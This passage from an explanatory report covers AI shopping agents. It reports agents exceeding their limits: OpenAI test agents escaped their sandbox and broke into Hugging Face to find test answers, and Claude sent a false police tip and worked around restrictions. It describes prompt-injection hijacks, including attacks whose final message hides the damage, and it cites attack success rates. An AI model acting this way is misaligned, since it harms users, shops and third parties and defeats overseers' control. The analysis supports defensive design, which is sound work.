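| Signed request | A valid signature from the real provider | Yes |
| Attestation | The program that the provider released, unaltered | Yes |
| Registration | A provider on the register | Yes |
| Certification | A current certificate | Yes |
| Behaviour | The usual typing and scrolling, but a sudden move from shoes to gift cards | Perhaps not |
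| Delegation credential | A genuine mandate for a different purchase | Not for gift cards |

Only the limits on what the agent may do give the shop a firm reason to refuse.

The shop should refuse the gift cards because the mandate is for a shoe. If the shop doesn't check, the wallet still won't release more than $99.99. Neither limit stops the agent from copying the user's past orders, since that involves no payment, so the shop also needs a scope that lets the agent buy without reading the account's history.

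A mandate doesn't stop a prompt injection that stays within its limits. If one shop sells the shoes for $94 and the other for $99.99, a hijacked agent can buy from the more expensive shop, and the user loses $5.99. An agent that works in the user's own logged-in session, as Comet does, has no mandate, so the user could lose as much as the saved card allows.

Asking the user to confirm the purchase would also stop the gift cards, provided the shop or the wallet sends the request, not the agent. Confirmation is still weak against an injection that only changes the agent's advice, because a user who has just read that the $99.99 shop is more reliable will approve the more expensive pair.

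### How often the attacks succeed

The published success rates for prompt injection run from zero to 95%, mostly because the tests differ in how many tries the attacker gets.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user hid it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. For agents that worked by looking at a screen and clicking, the rate was 3.13% overall and 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

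Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation beforehand. But the rates are per attempt and include beginners' failures, and an attacker who keeps trying succeeds more often. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a single attack on the model in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

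Newer models do much better on their makers' tests. According to the technology news site The Decoder, no attack worked on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's own software around the model. On a Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Opus 5.5, reports similar or better results on every prompt injection test it includes. It also describes the model as more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings.

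Zero out of 129 is a good result, but by the rule of three it is still compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.3%. An attacker outside Anthropic may also think of something the scenarios left out.

The hardest published test of several companies' models is *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which comes partly from Perplexity, the maker of Comet. The researchers collected injections from pages that a working browser agent had read over a year, and kept 32,187 of them. They tried the original injections on seven models in 1,024 tasks, and between 0.49% and 4.00% of the tasks ended in a successful attack. When an automated attacker could revise each injection up to 64 times, based on what had gone wrong in the previous attempt, the success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five.

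The revisions also changed which model looked safest. The original injections succeeded against Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, 0.59% of the time, compared with 2.05% for Sonnet 5. Once the attacker could adapt, the success rate rose to 95.41% against Kimi K2 and 30.66% against Sonnet 5. An assessor who certified assistants with a fixed set of hostile pages would have preferred Kimi K2, the model more vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

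Attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, succeeded less often than attacks that only had to change the agent's answer. Against Sonnet 5, the first kind succeeded 7.90% of the time and the second 40.57%. The lower rate is some reassurance to a shop worried about false orders, but not to a user who relies on the agent's advice.

None of these numbers measures the chance that a particular user's agent will be hijacked this week, which also depends on how often agents encounter injections. Chen, Zhang and colleagues started mostly from pages that a filter had already flagged, so their collection shows that injections exist on live sites but not how common they are. Their attacker could watch the agent fail and try again, which a real attacker can do only by running a copy of the same agent. The test ran in a sandbox with invented private data and left out some of the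 strongest models in the study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A success rate also doesn't measure the size of the loss, which depends on the limits placed on the agent.

### Two incidents in 2026

Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents in the test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) says it had switched off the safeguards used in its public products to measure what the models could do. It has since deactivated the research model that carried out most of the break-in.

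Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits its own AI-assisted monitoring with surfacing the attack, which it made public on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. OpenAI had already had warnings about its test agents. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents probing the company's internal network, but the staff saw no need to stop the test. On 5 July, they found signs of an administrator-level break-in to an internal server. OpenAI did not detect the activity it traced to the Hugging Face intrusion until 19 July. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July. OpenAI acknowledges in the report that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

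The second incident did far less harm but took much longer to surface. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies, or worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

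In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for the delay.

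Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude got around a restriction when it could not otherwise finish a task. Filters that look for hostile text would not catch this, because the pages contained none. The police site would not have learned much by reading the tip more carefully, because it was written as if by a person who might know something. A signed request would at least have given the site someone to contact.

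### Who can withdraw access, and how fast

Each scheme in the earlier sections has its own way to end an agent's access.

| Action | Who decides | How fast it works | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a delegation | The user or the shop | At once if the shop looks up every token; otherwise when the token expires | One agent, for one user |
| Remove a published key | The provider | Up to a day in the draft standard's example, while sites use stored copies | Every agent that signs with the key |
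| Drop a provider from a list of admitted agents | The site or its traffic filter | When the list changes | All the provider's agents, at every site that uses the list |
| Suspend an Android certificate | Google | Once it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm | Every user of the assistant's certified features |
| Strike a provider off the AI AGENT Act's register | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Left to rules the FTC would write | All the provider's agents, on every covered platform |
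| Switch the agent off | The provider | At once | Everyone who uses it |

A user who sees a strange order can revoke a single delegation without affecting anyone else, which is the narrowest way to withdraw access and one of the fastest. This works only if the user notices, but in most of the successful attacks in Gray Swan's competition, the final message hid the damage. The agent must also be unable to block the revocation. On a phone, an agent that controls the screen could press "Back" to stop the user from revoking its access, as trojans already do.

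Removing a provider's key stops a thief who has copied the private key. If a prompt injection on one web page has hijacked a few agents, the key is still safe, and removing it would shut out all the provider's customers.

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the AI AGENT Act's separate interface would make it easier to revoke an agent's access. If a shop ends a customer's own browser session to remove a hijacked agent, the agent may return when the customer signs in again.

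Providers can withdraw an agent's access more completely than anyone else. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations after its October report. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Under the bill, developers would have to report only a short list of severe events that happened outside structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example when they introduced the bill, but it began in a structured test, so a developer might not have to report a similar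 one.

None of these actions can start until someone notices the problem, which may take longer than the withdrawal itself. Suppose an injection on a popular page hijacks five agents an hour, and a cap limits each to $100. The loss is at most $500 an hour. If the provider needs eight days to notice, as OpenAI did after the July intrusion began, the loss could reach $96,000. If stored keys then remain in use for another day, that adds up to $12,000. Halving the detection time would save up to $48,000, four times as much as making the key removal instant.

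A shop would probably get complaints sooner than that. It can also spot patterns the provider can't, such as a run of gift-card orders from agents that came to buy shoes, while only the provider can see what its agents had read beforehand. They can combine this information only if the shop knows whom to contact and the provider answers. Withdrawing an agent's access doesn't cancel orders it has already placed, so a shop can hold unusual agent orders for a few hours before dispatch to leave time to cancel them.

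### Suspending the wrong agent

A platform that acts quickly will act on weak evidence, and some of the agents it suspends will have done nothing wrong.

Prompt injection detectors illustrate how often automatic suspensions could be mistaken. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a small detector that reads a page's underlying code. It caught about 98% of injected pages and wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean ones. Suppose a provider's agents read 10,000 pages a day, ten of which carry an injection. The detector would flag about ten injected pages and 135 clean ones, so if each flag led to a suspension, about 93% of suspensions would be mistakes. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general model they tried, flagged about 14% of clean pages, or about 1,400 false alarms a day in this example.

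The same detector is useful if a flag has a milder consequence, such as the agent skipping the page or asking its user before buying anything. Then a false alarm only delays the agent by a few seconds, and the platform can keep suspension for cases where something has actually happened.

Someone could also deliberately get an agent suspended. If a platform suspends every agent that misbehaves, a seller who dislikes a price-comparison agent can plant a prompt injection that makes it misbehave. An outsider who copied the agent's signature could misbehave under its identity from a different machine. The platform may also gain from a suspension, as Amazon would from keeping Comet out.

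When a platform suspends an agent, the provider needs to know what the agent allegedly did. A useful notice would give the time, the request and the page involved, so the provider could tell whether its agent had followed injected instructions, made its own mistake or never sent the request. A notice that mentions only "suspicious activity" is too vague for this. Details could help criminals adjust their software, but a platform can mostly address this by suspending the agent first, sending the details afterwards and leaving out how it detected the problem.

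An appeal helps only if it is decided before the business behind the agent fails, and the draft AI AGENT Act sets no deadline for a decision. To limit the damage, a platform could let a suspended agent read product pages, or fill a cart that the user pays for by hand, until the appeal is decided. If suspensions also lapsed unless the platform renewed them with new evidence, the work of justifying them would fall on the platform, which holds most of the evidence. The person who decides the appeal should not compete with the agent.

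### Who pays for the mistake

If a hijacked agent's purchase goes through, the attacker should pay but usually can't be found, so the loss falls on the user, the shop, the provider or a payment company. The law on this is unsettled. Davis Wright Tremaine writes that the rules on unauthorised transactions, cancelled contracts and consumer payments offer only partial analogies, and that the AI AGENT Act does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user.

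If an agent mistakenly orders size 8 when the user wanted size 9, the user is responsible under UETA, because the agent is the user's tool. UETA lets a person escape some mistakes made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. That rule probably doesn't help here, because the user's own agent made the mistake, so the user has to rely on the shop's returns policy.

If an agent is hijacked, who bears the loss depends largely on whether the payment counts as unauthorised. Under Regulation E, which covers American bank accounts, a transfer is not unauthorised if it was made by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's authority has ended. For credit cards, federal law caps the holder's loss from unauthorised use at $50, but a use is unauthorised only if the person had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Both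 rules concern payments made by a person. Software is not a person, so a court would have to decide whether the "person" is the agent's provider, or whether the user made the payment with the agent as a tool.

The second answer would follow the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Comet, which the court limited to computer-crime law. It would be awkward for users, because if their agents can enter a shop on this argument, the users would also count as having paid for the gift cards.

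If the Regulation E exception applies to an agent, the user's notice to the bank shifts the risk of later transfers to the bank. The speed of revocation then determines both the size of the losses and who pays them. A user who revokes the agent's permission at the shop at 9 a.m. but does not tell the bank until noon could bear the losses from those three hours.

There is a good case for making the provider pay for hijacks. It chooses the model and the safeguards, sees attacks across all its users and can insure itself, while a user can do little more than stop using the agent. European open banking already makes an outside firm bear the final loss when it is at fault. But the provider does not control the page with the planted text. That page may belong to the shop, which may also have failed to compare the order with the mandate. A strict rule would also burden small developers and would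 do nothing for people who run their own agents.

Dividing the loss according to which check failed seems fairer. The shop would pay if it sold gift cards when the mandate was for shoes, the wallet would pay if it released more than the cap, and the provider would pay for a hijack that stayed within the limits. Companies can already write such terms, and Davis Wright Tremaine advises them to cover security, logging, incident notification and liability in their contracts with agent suppliers. Consumers get the provider's standard terms, which may put the loss on them, as Google's do for Gemini.

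Any such division needs evidence of what the agent read. An investigator can see from the mandate and the receipt that the agent bought the wrong thing. To tell a hijack from a misreading, the investigator would also need the page as it stood when the agent opened it, which a log of the agent's clicks and purchases may not include.
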